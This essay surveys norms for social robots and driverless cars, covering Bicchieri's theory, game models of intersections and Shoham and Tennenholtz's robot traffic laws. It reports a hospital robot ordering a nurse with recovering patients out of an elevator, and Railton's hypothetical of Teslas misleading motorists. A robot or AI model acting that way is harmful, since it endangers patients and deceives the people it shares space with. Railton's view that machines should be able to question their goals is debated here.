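# Norms for robots that share space with people and with each other

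## Norms, sanctions and shared space

A social robot is one that works among people, who expect it to follow their norms of interaction, such as waiting its turn or keeping a passage clear. Hospital delivery robots, a familiar example, carry goods between departments. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) notes that they share corridors and elevators with people. Research on how social robots should behave draws heavily on older work in philosophy, law and psychology about the norms people apply to each other.

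When one of these robots, carrying clean linen, meets a nurse with a trolley in a corridor too narrow for two, one of them has to stop or back into a doorway. If the robot keeps coming and the nurse has to haul the trolley backwards, she will probably be annoyed in a different way than she would be at a jammed door, because she thinks the robot should have waited. She is making a normative evaluation, which means she is judging conduct as correct or incorrect rather than describing what happened or predicting what will happen next. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), who use a hospital hallway as one of their examples, observe that people mostly leave such norms unstated. Staff expect a robot to move without blocking or scaring anyone, at a speed others can adjust to, and the purpose of these expectations becomes clear when a robot violates them.

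### Habit, norm and convention

A norm is a standard that a community expects its members to follow, and others may object when someone breaks it. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, written for people who build robots, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction to perform or not to perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community (i) in fact follow the instruction and (ii) demand of each other that they follow it. They call the first condition prevalence and the second normative demand. Queuing for coffee meets both conditions. Putting milk in coffee is common, but nobody demands it of anyone else, so it is a widespread preference rather than a norm.

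Demand varies in strength, and English expresses it with phrases ranging from "it is suggested" to "it is required". Malle and colleagues propose a scale on which 0 stands for a prohibited action, 0.5 for an optional one and 1 for a prescribed one. In the corridor, "make way for a patient on a bed" would be close to 1, and "say excuse me when you pass" would be a good deal lower. Prevalence and demand usually rise together, but when a norm is changing, people sometimes go on demanding conduct that fewer and fewer of them practise.

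The two conditions help to judge whether yielding to robots is a norm. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found that pedestrians on city sidewalks typically stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction while the robot held its course, and named this pattern "robot privilege", a tacit expectation that humans will yield. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), another field study, also found that people consistently gave way and that the robot rarely moved first. Both studies establish that yielding is prevalent, but the evidence that the community demands it is weaker. A shop owner recalled that a robot honked at him when he stood in front of it, but it would take reproach from passers-by, not the machine, to show such a demand. People who step aside may only be avoiding a collision. When asked, people can also prefer that the robot yield. In a user study by Lichtenthäler and colleagues,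 summarised in the review *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, participants favoured the robot that stopped to let a person pass.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri locates norms in what people believe about one another. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, builds a social norm out of two kinds of expectation and a preference that hangs on them:

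- An empirical expectation is the belief that a sufficiently large part of the relevant group conforms.
- A normative expectation is the belief that a sufficiently large part of the group thinks one ought to conform, and may sanction those who do not.
- A conditional preference is a preference for conforming on condition that one holds both of those expectations.

Normative expectations are beliefs about other people's beliefs, and they need not match one's own opinion. A nurse may think it silly that porters always wait for doctors in the corridor and still make sure her own porter waits. Bicchieri predicts that when people's own opinions conflict with what they think the group believes, they will act on the latter. A group can therefore maintain a norm that nearly every member privately dislikes, because each sees the others comply and assumes they approve. Malle and colleagues' definition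 has more trouble with this case because it is based on what people do and demand, and here everyone complies and many may demand compliance without meaning it. A robot that learned norms by watching the ward would learn the disliked norm along with the others.

Conventions need less. A convention is a regular solution to a coordination problem that each party follows because the others do. If everyone in the corridor keeps to the right, a newcomer who wants to get through has every reason to keep right too, and keeping left would have served equally well had everyone settled on that. In Bicchieri's terms the empirical expectation and the conditional preference are enough, and no belief about what others think one ought to do has to come in. (Somebody still has to turn "keep to the side" into a distance. The developers of a delivery robot for narrow residential hallways, in *Look Further*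 (2026), chose its running position so as to leave a person 0.7 metres, a width based on the forearm-to-forearm breadth of 40-year-old American men, while keeping some clearance from the opposite wall in case a resident stepped out of a door.)

For Bicchieri, a social norm addresses a different kind of problem, in which the individual's interests conflict with the group's. Her example is the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Suppose two wards share the corridor, and each can either return its empty trolleys to the storeroom or leave them there. The table ranks the outcomes for one ward, first without a norm and then with one, following Bicchieri's payoffs.

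| What the two wards do | Rank without a norm | Rank with a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both clear their trolleys | Second | Best |
| This ward clears, the other does not | Worst | Worst |
| This ward does not clear, the other does | Best | Third |
| Neither clears | Third | Second |

Without a norm, each ward does better by leaving its trolleys in the corridor, whatever the other ward does, so the corridor fills up. With the norm, clearing them becomes the better choice if the other ward also clears its own, partly because a ward that leaves its trolleys out now faces complaints. But leaving them is still better if the other ward does the same, so the norm holds only as long as each ward expects the other to keep it.

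The line between convention and norm is not always clear. In a large crowd, a person who walks on the wrong side mostly harms himself, but when a robot and a nurse meet in a tight corridor, a robot that drifts to the left also hinders the nurse. Bicchieri allows that parties to a two-person convention might agree on penalties for carelessness. She argues that whether the convention has then become a norm depends on whether they follow it because they want to coordinate or because they fear the penalty. Driving on the right began as a convention, but a driver who ignores it now faces penalties as well as a failure to coordinate.

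### Law, house rules and moral rules

Bicchieri describes a legal norm as an explicit, mandatory rule, formally established by the state, that specifies whom it binds and what happens to those who break it. A fire regulation against blocking an escape route would be a legal norm. The understanding that linen deliveries give way to patients is a social norm, since nobody enacted it or defined its exact scope.

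In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast say they think law can exist without a state. They define social norms as a community's evaluations of behaviour as deserving approval or disapproval, which any representative member can be expected to share. A community has a legal order when an identifiable person or body announces those evaluations publicly, with enough clarity, stability and impartiality for others to rely on them. They call this person or body a classification institution, after machine-learning classifiers such as spam filters. Medieval Iceland had a Law Speaker who could settle what the law was. Ancient Athens had a legal order to a significant degree but no specialised agency to enforce it.

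Their model has two buyers and a seller who deal with each other over many periods. The seller can profit from actions that hurt a buyer, and a buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to deal in the next period. It takes a boycott by both buyers to deter the seller. But each buyer has a private view of what counts as a breach and loses something by boycotting, so neither will start a boycott without expecting the other to join. A public classification of breaches solves this if both buyers consult it, each knows the other does, and it agrees with each buyer's own view often enough to make boycotting worth the loss. It would fail if it ignored either buyer's interests, because the boycott needs both.

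Two wards can take the place of the buyers, and the robot's supplier the place of the seller. One ward counts it as barging when the robot passes within arm's length, the other only when it touches somebody. Without a shared definition, they will rarely refuse to use the robot in the same week, and the supplier can tolerate a refusal by one ward. If the head of nursing issues a notice defining barging, both wards can object on the same occasions. Hadfield and Weingast thus add to Bicchieri's account of why one person conforms an explanation of how people with different opinions come to punish the same conduct. They also make ordinary people part of the enforcement, and doubt that the rule of law is feasible where a state agency does all of it. The notice might even count as a small legal order in their usage, but it is simpler to keep the word "law" for the state's rules and call the notice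 a house rule.

Moral rules differ from all of these because, as Bicchieri uses the term, they have universal content and our allegiance to them does not depend on what others do. An example is the norm against harming others without reason. The fact that nobody else clears the corridor is a tolerable excuse for leaving a trolley out, but running into patients is inexcusable even if everybody else does it. Arnold and Scheutz point out that the distinction is less clear with robots, because a person who has to trust a machine may read moral meaning into a lapse of manners.

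### Sanctions and queries

Hospital staff have taken offence at robots. Mutlu and Forlizzi studied an autonomous delivery robot on an acute medical ward and an obstetrics unit, and according to the review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, staff on the medical ward hardly tolerated it. A blog post, *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, reproduces magazine coverage of Mutlu's research in which one employee complained, "It doesn't have the manners we teach our children." Some staff kicked the robot. On the calmer post-natal ward, the same robot with the same settings fitted in well. The reports of kicking are second-hand, and kicking alone is weak evidence of a norm because people kick other machines too. The remark about manners is better evidence, because the employee named a standard that the robot failed to meet.

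A sanction is a penalty that others impose because a norm was broken. Informal sanctions include a rebuke, a kick (if the robot's rudeness and not just its slowness provoked it) and ward staff quietly refusing to load the robot. Formal sanctions come from someone with the authority to impose them, such as a hospital that bans the robot from a floor, or a regulator that fines the company running it or suspends its permit. A delivery robot loses nothing from a rebuke unless its makers have built it to learn from one. For the most part, the penalty has to affect the people and organisations responsible for the robot.

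Scholars disagree about whether a norm needs sanctions to exist. Bicchieri ties norms closely to sanctions and counts guilt and shame as internal sanctions. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition because a community might uphold a norm without ever having to punish anyone. Their position suits robots better. A robot that always waits for the nurse is never rebuked, but the norm that it should wait is still in force because she would be entitled to object if it did not.

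Often the first response to a breach is a question. A query is a demand by others that an agent, or those who answer for it, explain what it did or perceived. It can be informal, as when the nurse asks the technician "Didn't it see me?", or formal, as when a safety authority orders the operator to hand over sensor logs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports a theory by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood that the function of norms is to let us hold each other to account, which distinguishes them from mere shared practices. Unlike a sanction, a query leaves room for a justification, such as that the robot was carrying blood to an operating theatre. Arnold and Scheutz treat such answers as part of following norms competently, since someone accused of a breach may have to explain why a norm did not apply. When a robot instead asks a human what it is looking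 at or what it should do, it is making a confirmation request.

### What counts as an agent

None of this requires the robot to have an inner life. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes intelligent agents as systems that perceive their environment and act autonomously for a time to achieve goals, perhaps improving as they learn. Such an agent chooses between courses of action, but the description makes no claim about consciousness. The linen robot qualifies because its sensors register the trolley, it has a delivery to make, and its program selects between stopping and going on. The trolley is not an agent because it does none of these things. The study also counts humans and organisations as agents, so the hospital is one too, and it can answer a query that the robot cannot.

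People can judge a robot by norms that its software does not represent. Arnold and Scheutz argue that norms apply as soon as a machine enters a social space, however explicitly or poorly its software handles them. Many robots do not represent norms at all, but Ribino and Lodato have built a system that does. In it, a robot on its way to collect a parcel bumps into someone and changes its plan so that it can apologise.

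### Two questions about any encounter

In the corridor example, the robot has failed to wait and the nurse wants to know why. Two questions are enough to distinguish most of the possible answers.

The robot may not have perceived what mattered. Its sensors may have missed the trolley altogether, or they may have detected an obstacle of a certain size but missed the fact that would have changed the verdict, such as a patient lying on it.

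Even a robot that perceives everything relevant can face a norm conflict, in which it cannot satisfy all the norms that apply. Arnold and Scheutz give the example of a visitor who speaks to a robot in a busy hallway. Courtesy calls for the robot to stop and answer, but stopping blocks the way. A priority order settles such conflicts by ranking the norms. A right of way is narrower and determines only which of two parties may go first.

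The elevators at St. Olavs Hospital in Norway show why it helps to keep the questions separate. The hospital's robots follow fixed routes, navigate by laser and, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels* (2021), carry sensors for avoiding people. ELE Times reports that the robots initially had priority over all other elevator users, and that one told a nurse who was moving patients in recovery to leave the elevator because the robot was using it. Better sensors would not have helped her, because the fault was in the ranking, which put robots ahead of everyone, including patients. If the robots had been programmed to yield to patients but had failed to detect one, the nurse would still have had to leave the elevator, and changing the ranking would not have helped.

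## Why cars at an intersection need norms but no full ethical theory

A driverless car and a car with a human driver reach an intersection at about the same moment. They are headed to different places, each would arrive sooner by going first, and neither would gain from a collision. The philosopher Peter Railton (2022) built much of a lecture series at Oxford on encounters like this one. He argues that machines can live by norms alongside people and each other without being full moral agents. Kiener points out in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022* that Railton's subject is the partially intelligent systems already in use rather than a future superintelligence.

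In an interview with the philosopher Katrien Devolder, Railton described the crossing as a coordination problem among agents whose goals differ but are largely compatible. If every car pushes ahead at once, none gets through. They all do better by settling on a pattern that each can expect the others to follow, whether through signals or habits that drivers already share.

Railton explains how a car can have interests, odd as that may seem, by comparing it to a college. A college has no feelings, but it has purposes that events can advance or set back. Its board may refuse to sell the college's oil shares because the members think a sale would harm the college, even though every member would personally like to sell. A driverless car has goals in the same limited sense, since its software ranks outcomes and selects the action with the best expected result.

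### Regard without feeling

For the cars to do better together, each has to take some account of the others. Railton told Devolder that this can mean giving some weight to another agent's value function, which is its ranking of outcomes, and "does not have to mean caring with a warm heart". In his example, automated fishing boats that value only their own catch will overfish, as people do, but boats that also give some value to how the others fare can learn to fish sustainably. In his second lecture, Railton (2022) cites work at the AI company DeepMind in which learning agents solved problems of this type once they attached at least some value to other players' outcomes.

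He treats obligation in a similar way. Someone who has promised to repay a loan by a certain date is obliged to do so, and faces a penalty for failing, whatever he feels about it. A machine that provides a service under contract could be obliged in that sense. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, adds that we already deal with governments, companies and universities, which are unfeeling agents that make commitments and hold themselves to norms. This comparison is weak because companies consist of people, and their employees' consciences may be what makes them keep their commitments. The DeepMind agents are better evidence because they had no consciences.

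People would have duties towards the cars as well. A driver could make a small movement that a driverless car would interpret as the start of a merge, then squeeze in when the car makes room. Railton told Devolder that one driver might get away with this. If people did it generally, the cars would learn to block them in advance, and everybody would again obstruct each other at intersections. He concludes that people owe such cars honest signals, for much the same reasons they owe them to other people.

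That is a prediction, and it assumes that the cars learn from experience or that their makers adjust them. But according to Railton, something similar has already happened. Drivers in California discovered that early Waymo cars, which were easy to recognise, would stop and wait if anyone jumped in ahead of them. Traffic piled up behind, and the cars had to become more assertive.

A car can only respond to other drivers if it notices what they are doing, and Railton counts noticing the relevant features of a situation as a big part of ethics. When a car in the next lane leaves a gap, its driver may be inviting someone in or about to speed up. One way to tell is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the goals that would explain another vehicle's movements. According to Railton, cars that do this merge better in simulations than cars that calculate only speeds and distances.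 He also wants a car to recognise when it does not know the local custom and to make a confirmation request, as a visitor might ask a passenger whether drivers here nudge forward into a stream of pedestrians.

### The crossing as a game

A simple game with made-up figures illustrates the value of a shared pattern. Two cars choose at the same moment, without signalling, whether to go or yield.

| | The other car goes | The other car yields |
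|---|---|---|
| This car goes | −100 each | 3 for this car, 2 for the other |
| This car yields | 2 for this car, 3 for the other | 1 each |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. "I go, you yield" is an equilibrium here, and so is the reverse, but with no rule and no signal the cars cannot tell which of the two to play. The only equilibrium that treats them alike has each car going with some probability *p*, set so that going and yielding are worth the same:

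- Going is worth 3(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is 3 − 103*p*.
- Yielding is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*.

The two are equal when *p* is 1/52. Each car then averages about 1.02, and both cars wait in about 96 out of 100 meetings.

If we add the rule that the first car to arrive goes, each car gets 3 when it arrives first and 2 when it arrives second, an average of 2.5 if each comes first half the time. The rule is a convention in the sense used above, and even a selfish car has reason to follow it. The second car would crash if it went, and the first would get 1 instead of 3 if it yielded.

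Cars would still need the rule even if each gave the other's score as much weight as its own. Without a rule or a signal, they would go slightly less often, 3 times in 208, and would still average about 1.02. Railton accepts that a willingness to cooperate does not always settle who goes first. For example, passengers getting on and off a subway train need a convention, which varies from place to place.

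Elsewhere in the lecture, Railton compares intersections to the prisoner's dilemma, but the comparison is loose. Defecting is always the better choice in that dilemma, whereas a car at this crossing does better to yield if the other is going. The comparison is closer when a driver can gain by breaking the pattern. A driver who knows that a driverless car always yields can go every time and get 3, while the car gets 2 and holds up the traffic behind it. Similarly, a driver may speed past a queue at a roadworks and try to cut in at the front. The others close their gaps to keep him out, and Railton thinks driverless cars must be able to do the same. Here the convention has become a norm enforced by a sanction. In the game, a mild sanction is enough, because a car gains by pushing in only if the car whose turn it is insists on going in fewer than one in 52 meetings.

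For situations like these, Railton wants cars to be "reasonable" in Thomas Hobbes's sense. A reasonable agent offers cooperation first, without a guarantee that others will return it, cooperates when others offer to, and forgives those who lapse and then mend their ways. A car might signal "I defer" and let a stranger through, expecting similar treatment from other strangers later. Railton points to busy intersections in Vietnam, where streams of motorbikes, cars and pedestrians cross without lanes or lights. He also cites experiments in small-scale societies around the world, in which nobody who was free to keep a whole sum of money did so, and people often turned down unfair offers at their own expense. This is good evidence that people are not purely selfish, but it does not show that cars must share those motives to take turns at a quiet crossing, where a convention and decent sensors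 would do.

### Misjudging who came first

So far both cars have known which of them arrived first. Now let each car misjudge this with probability *e*, independently of the other. If neither is wrong, one goes and one yields. The same happens if both are wrong, only with the roles swapped. The losses come when exactly one car is wrong. With probability *e*(1 − *e*) the first to arrive thinks it was second, and both yield. With the same probability the second thinks it was first, and both go. The average for each car is therefore

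2.5[1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*)] + *e*(1 − *e*)(1 − 100) = 2.5 − 104*e*(1 − *e*).

| Error rate of each car | Average for each car |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.5% | 1.98 |
| 1% | 1.47 |
| 1.44% | 1.02 |
| 2% | 0.46 |
| 5% | −2.44 |

An error rate of about 1.4% cancels the whole gain from having a rule. Such a small rate is enough because cars with a rule rely on it. Without a rule, cars hardly ever go and collide about once in 2,700 meetings, but with a rule and a 1.4% error rate, they would collide about once in 70.

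Selfish cars would abandon the rule at a lower error rate than that. When a car believes it is first, another car also goes with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Once that exceeds 1/52, at an error rate just under 1%, the car does better to yield anyway.

A careful car cannot protect itself from another car's mistakes. If one car never makes a mistake and the other is wrong at rate *e*, both get an average payoff of 2.5 − 52*e*, so the careful car loses as much as the careless one. Other road users therefore have grounds to demand accuracy without appealing to any ethical theory, because their own payoff from the rule depends on how well other cars perceive. They also have reason to ask questions after a near miss.

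Nearly all the loss comes from cars that go when they should have waited, so it makes sense for a car to yield when in doubt. If only the first car to arrive made mistakes, each car would lose just 0.15 at an error rate of 10%. But drivers in California learned to push past cars that yield in every doubtful case.

The threshold is only a rough guide, because real drivers creep forward, watch each other and brake. If the penalty for a botched meeting were 10 instead of 100, each car could err about 11% of the time before the gain disappeared.

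### Who has to wait

Better sensors would not help two cars that rank their norms differently. Suppose car A gives priority to whichever car arrives first, and car B to whichever car is on the main road. If A arrives first and B is on the main road, both go. If B arrives first and A is on the main road, both yield. If order of arrival is unrelated to which road a car is on, the two norms conflict in half of all meetings, and the average falls to −23.5, even though both cars have perceived everything correctly.

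A shared priority order removes this loss, but many orders would do so equally well. Any rule that sends exactly one car through produces 5 points in total, so we can't choose between them by comparing totals. The rules differ in who has to wait and gets only 2, and that person can fairly ask why. If the main road always has priority, someone who lives on the side street gets 2 at every meeting. She has reason to prefer this rule to none, because without one she would get 1.02. But she also has reason to complain, because taking turns would have given her an average of 2.5.

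Some junctions don't settle who goes first. Railton mentions a Y-shaped one where both roads have equal priority, so two cars could wait for each other indefinitely. Another problem is that one group may claim too much. He imagines Teslas that share information and mislead other motorists in a crowded car park so that Tesla owners get more of the spaces. Although the cars would be coordinating very well, he expects the public to lose trust in them and demand regulation. Railton takes from Hobbes the principle that nobody should claim a right on the road that they would not grant to everyone else, so a driver cannot demand priority over a pedestrian simply for being in a car.

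An article in ERCIM News similarly advises the makers of driverless cars to propose ways of behaving and ask road users for a compromise, instead of trying to find moral truths. Road users cannot negotiate anew at every crossing. *Resource-Rational Contractualism*, a paper on moral psychology, argues that people instead use rules and rough heuristics that approximate the agreements they would reach if they had time to negotiate. "First to arrive goes" could be such a heuristic, and engineers have proposed formal right-of-way rules that serve a similar purpose for driverless cars.

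### Whether a machine can break a norm

One might object that a car that goes out of turn has only malfunctioned, and is no more to blame than a toaster that burns the bread. On this view, we can judge only the conduct of the people who built the car, sold it or put it on the road.

Much of this is right. Penalties have to reach the people and companies behind a car, as they do with a delivery robot. California's regulators, for instance, act against the companies. Railton's comparison with corporations does not change this, because a corporation can pay damages out of its own funds and a car today has none. He did suggest to Devolder that trading programs might one day accumulate their own money.

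The objection goes too far when it treats every breach as a malfunction. The early Waymo cars that waited too long and the Norwegian hospital robots that had priority in the elevators were apparently working as designed, yet people had grounds to object to both. Conversely, a car whose radio fails has malfunctioned without wronging anyone at the crossing. A malfunction is a departure from what the maker intended, but other road users judge a car by their own standard, which the maker may never have considered.

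People can also judge a car's conduct without assigning blame. They can know that a car went out of turn before anyone knows whether a sensor, a programmer or a badly painted line was responsible. The other driver needs that judgment immediately, because it affects whether she should rely on the car at the next crossing. Railton suggests that vehicles could have reputations, as drivers and passengers of ride services do now, and could share information about ratings that did not match how a vehicle behaved. Such a rating would describe the vehicle's conduct and would be useful even if the manufacturer alone deserved the blame.

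Railton told Devolder that an autonomous system may do something very different from what its programmers intended. If a car learned to block other drivers because people kept tricking it, the mistake would not be in any line of code. Its makers would still be responsible for releasing a car that could learn this, but the people who tricked it would share the responsibility.

### When the norms themselves are bad

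A second objection is to the norms themselves. Philosophers of technology have listed seven problems with robots that comply with norms, and several concern justice. One is norm bias: a company that asks its own staff how a receptionist robot should behave may end up with the habits of the majority culture, and the robot may ask a Muslim visitor to remove her veil. Experts who choose the norms can slip into paternalism, such as by building a robot that ignores anyone who swears. Voting on the norms risks a tyranny of the majority, in which 49% of users have to live with a robot that they think behaves badly.

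It can also be unclear what a community wants. The privately disliked norms that Bicchieri describes are cases of pluralistic ignorance. Psychologists found it among American college students, many of whom joined in heavy drinking without knowing how many others disliked it too. A robot that follows such a norm makes it look even more popular. People may also keep following a norm they have openly rejected, because that is easiest. Staff at a firm that sincerely supports equal treatment might still ask for a masculine voice on the robot that gives instructions.

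Norms also change. Handshakes largely disappeared within weeks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and a robot with an outdated list of norms would have kept offering its hand. Regular updates do not fully solve this, because the first people to abandon a norm look exactly like people who are breaking it. Finally, robots can change norms by their presence. Patients on a ward with a nurse-like robot would have to learn not to ask it for more painkillers, and some regular users of voice assistants start speaking to people in curt commands.

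These problems are a strong objection to the view that a robot behaves well whenever it follows local norms. They are a weaker objection to the intersection argument, which doesn't depend on existing norms being good. It depends only on cars doing better with a shared pattern than without one, and on other people judging them by that pattern. Ignoring norms wouldn't make a robot neutral either, because its designers would still have decided who waits, and other people would find it harder to predict. When norms are unstable or unclear, it matters even more that a car gets them right. A car that follows last year's right-of-way rule has the norm wrong, like the car that ranked the main road above order of arrival, and seeing the road perfectly won't correct that.

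Developers can partly remedy this by asking people in private which norms they really endorse, including minorities when they do so, and continuing to revise the list. Railton would go further and give machines some independence. He notes that three- and four-year-old children in a range of cultures refuse to follow an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair, and he thinks it more dangerous to build highly capable machines that cannot question their goals than to build ones that can. At an intersection, however, a car that decides for itself which rules to respect is harder to predict, and predictability was the whole benefit of the norms. Railton suggests that a machine should be able to pause what it is doing and seek more information or advice. This is safer than letting it act on its own judgment, but a car that stops in the middle of an intersection to ask for advice is still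 a hazard.

### What ethical theory is still needed for

Railton doubts that anyone could program a complete ethics into a car, because philosophers still disagree about the fundamental principles. Even if they agreed, applying the principles would take a lot of judgment, for example about what counts as a harm in a particular case. He considers W. D. Ross's theory perhaps the closest to common sense in Western societies. Ross held that we have several basic duties that can conflict, and that no strict rule determines which matters more in a given case, so his theory gives programmers no priority order to use. Railton expects machines to learn ethical competence much as children do, by observing people and working with them, until a car in heavy traffic can strike a workable balance between forcefulness and deference.

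Others would give the machine an ethical theory. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben argues that engineers should tackle the problem of cooperation directly instead of imitating human moral psychology. He draws on John Rawls for a maximin principle, which favours the option whose worst-off party does best. In *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, Della Foresta (2020) regards consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, as the most plausible basis for a machine ethic.

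Maximizing the total and maximin can favor different rules even at an intersection. Suppose a bus with 40 passengers keeps meeting the same car with one person in it, and each person gets 3 points for going first and 2 for waiting. Maximizing the total sends the bus first every time. Maximin, applied over many meetings, would have them take turns, because otherwise the car's driver always gets 2 while everyone on the bus gets 3. Whoever sets the rule has to decide how to weigh a small loss that always falls on one person against a larger total loss spread over many, because neither sensor data nor the usefulness of having a convention can settle that.

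Opinion polls are an unreliable way to decide what a driverless car should do. For several years Railton asked his students in Michigan whether a driverless car should swerve to spare five people in a crosswalk if this would kill its only occupant. Approval rose from 35% to 65%. When the swerve would instead kill someone on a side walkway, approval stayed between 70% and 80%. He admits that these were informal classroom polls, but a company that had programmed its cars to follow the first year's majority view would have been at odds with the majority a few years later.

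People also need theory, or at least moral argument, to criticise the norms they already share. Railton asks what would have happened if a powerful, well-meaning machine had tried in 1970 to maximise human welfare as the experts of the time understood it. Those experts classed same-sex attraction as a mental disorder, and the machine would have entrenched that error. Railton says attitudes changed because gay people lived openly in ways that the prevailing norms condemned, and others gradually saw that the norms were wrong. A robot that had learned its norms by watching people in 1970 would have classed that conduct as a violation.

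## Traffic laws for robots, from a grid to a hospital

When only robots use a space, its designers can choose the traffic rules before any robot moves, whereas human drivers inherit theirs. In *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992), the computer scientists Shoham and Tennenholtz called such rules social laws, meaning restrictions that are fixed in advance for all robots and stop them from obstructing each other. They developed the idea in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995).

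Stanford was planning at the time to put about 100 mobile robots into one building, with members of the department each programming their own. One programmer could control them all, but he would have to foresee every interaction and rewrite the programs whenever a robot joined or left. Alternatively, the programmers could program their own robots as they liked and leave the robots to resolve conflicts as they arose, by appealing to a central controller or negotiating with each other. With many robots, the appeals could overwhelm the controller, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step. A social law reduces the need for both appeals and negotiation. For instance, if every robot keeps to the right of its path, no two meet head-on.

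### A small grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz model the building as a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. At each tick of a shared clock, a robot stays put or moves to a neighbouring square. Two robots collide if they are on the same square at the same time.

Their first traffic law is for robots that cannot sense each other at all. It sends them all around a single loop through every square and forbids them to stop. On a grid of four rows and four columns, the loop runs in this order:

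| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

After square 16 a robot returns to square 1. Every robot advances one square per tick, so the gaps between them never change, and robots that start on different squares never collide. Each robot can reach any square within 15 ticks. But a robot on square 2 with a delivery for the neighboring square 1 has to go almost all the way around. The average trip takes 8 ticks, compared with 2⅔ by the shortest route. The detour gets worse as the grid grows. With *n* rows, the average trip is 3*n*/4 times as long as it needs to be, which is 75 times for 100 rows.

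To do better, the robots need to sense their neighbours. They could then take direct routes and give way to any robot coming from the right. But if four robots reach a crossing together from four sides, each must give way to the one on its right, and none of them can move.

The second law avoids this with one-way streets. It divides the grid into blocks of 2*m* by 2*m* squares, where *m* is the number of robots, and neighbouring streets between the blocks run in opposite directions. At most two robots can then be waiting to enter a junction, one along the row and one along the column. The first to arrive goes first, and if they arrive together, the one on the column does. A robot may turn only a small fixed number of times, *k*, before it enters a block.

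After one long wait inside the block, the robot crosses from one corner to the opposite corner in exactly 4*m* − 2 steps, by any route through its destination. Since all robots need the same number of steps, one that set off later is always farther from the opposite corner, so it cannot be on the same square as an earlier one.

Suppose a robot would need *t* ticks on an empty grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that under the second law it can always arrive within *t* + 2*n* + *o*(*n*) ticks, where *o*(*n*) becomes negligible relative to *n* as the grid grows. A trip of *n* squares therefore takes about three times as long as it would without other robots. Most of the extra time is the long wait, when the robot can switch off its motor, so long trips use hardly any extra energy. The proof holds only if there are *O*(√*n*) robots, meaning at most a fixed multiple of √*n*, so making the grid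 four times as wide only doubles the number of robots allowed.

Another law, for more crowded grids, applies the corner-to-corner method to the whole grid at once. The table's last column shows what each law guarantees on a grid with 100 rows.

| Law | What robots must sense | Number of robots | Time to reach a goal | With 100 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loop | Nothing | Fewer than *n* | Order of *n*² | Up to 9,999 ticks |
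| One-way streets | Robots one square away | *O*(√*n*) | *t* + 2*n* + *o*(*n*) | About 300 for a 100-square trip, plus the *o*(*n*) term |
| Corner to corner | Nothing | Fewer than *n* | 4*n* | 400 ticks |

The *o*(*n*) term matters on grids of ordinary size. In *An Analysis of Social Laws in the Presence of Rogue Agents*, Southey simulated a slightly modified version of the second law with eight robots on a 48-by-48 grid. The robots took an average of 158 ticks to reach a goal. The shortest route averages 32 ticks, and adding 2*n* gives only 128.

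### Useful laws and how hard they are to find

A law against all movement would prevent every collision, but it would also stop robots from delivering anything. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore select certain focal states, such as being at the storeroom or being at the ward. They call a law useful if a robot in any focal state has a lawful plan that is certain to take it to any other, whatever the other robots lawfully do. Stricter laws make the other robots more predictable but leave each robot fewer actions to plan with.

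They invented the traffic laws by hand. They also prove that finding useful laws for any given set of robots and goals is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

Useful laws are hard to find because a prohibition that helps robots through one passage can block another. Suppose that keeping left gets a robot through one passage only if the law forbids keeping right, and that keeping right gets it through the next only if the law forbids keeping left. No law lets both actions work, so the designer has to find another action for one of the passages, and that action may need a prohibition that blocks a third. With hundreds of passages, the designer needs a single set of prohibitions that works for all of them. Shoham and Tennenholtz's proof uses a chain of such conflicts to show that finding a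 useful law is as hard as a standard problem in logic.

The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because designers need to find a law only once, before the robots start work. The problem also becomes manageable if a robot's state splits into a few separate parts, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part.

### When the assumptions fail

The proofs assume that robots perceive their neighbours correctly, that all of them obey, and that no robot's errand matters more than another's.

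The second law depends on perception. When a linen robot on a row and a medicine robot on a column reach a junction at the same tick, the linen robot must wait. If it fails to detect the medicine robot, both enter and collide. If only the medicine robot fails to detect the other, they don't collide, because the medicine robot was entitled to go anyway. As with the cars in the previous section, the damage comes from going when one should have waited. The single loop needs no sensors, but it needs perfect timing. If robots occupy squares 5 and 6 and the one in front misses a tick, the one behind runs into it.

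Shoham and Tennenholtz left open what would happen if some robots disobeyed. Southey added one disobedient robot to his eight and ran each simulation for 10 million ticks.

| What the ninth robot does | Average goals reached by each obedient robot | Goals reached by the ninth robot |
|---|---|---|
| (No ninth robot) | 63,402 | – |
| Obeys, but breaks down at random for a while | 60,712 | 32,217 |
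| Parks in a junction permanently | 1 | – |
| Takes the shortest route and ignores the others | 63,300 | 318,122 |
| Takes short routes but dodges the others | 63,377 | 313,870 |

The parked robot was by far the most destructive. The law forbids entering an occupied square, so the others queued behind it, and within 300 ticks all eight were stuck. It did not have to be malicious, since a robot that broke down for good in the same junction would have the same effect. (Delivery robots on sidewalks have also managed to block each other.)

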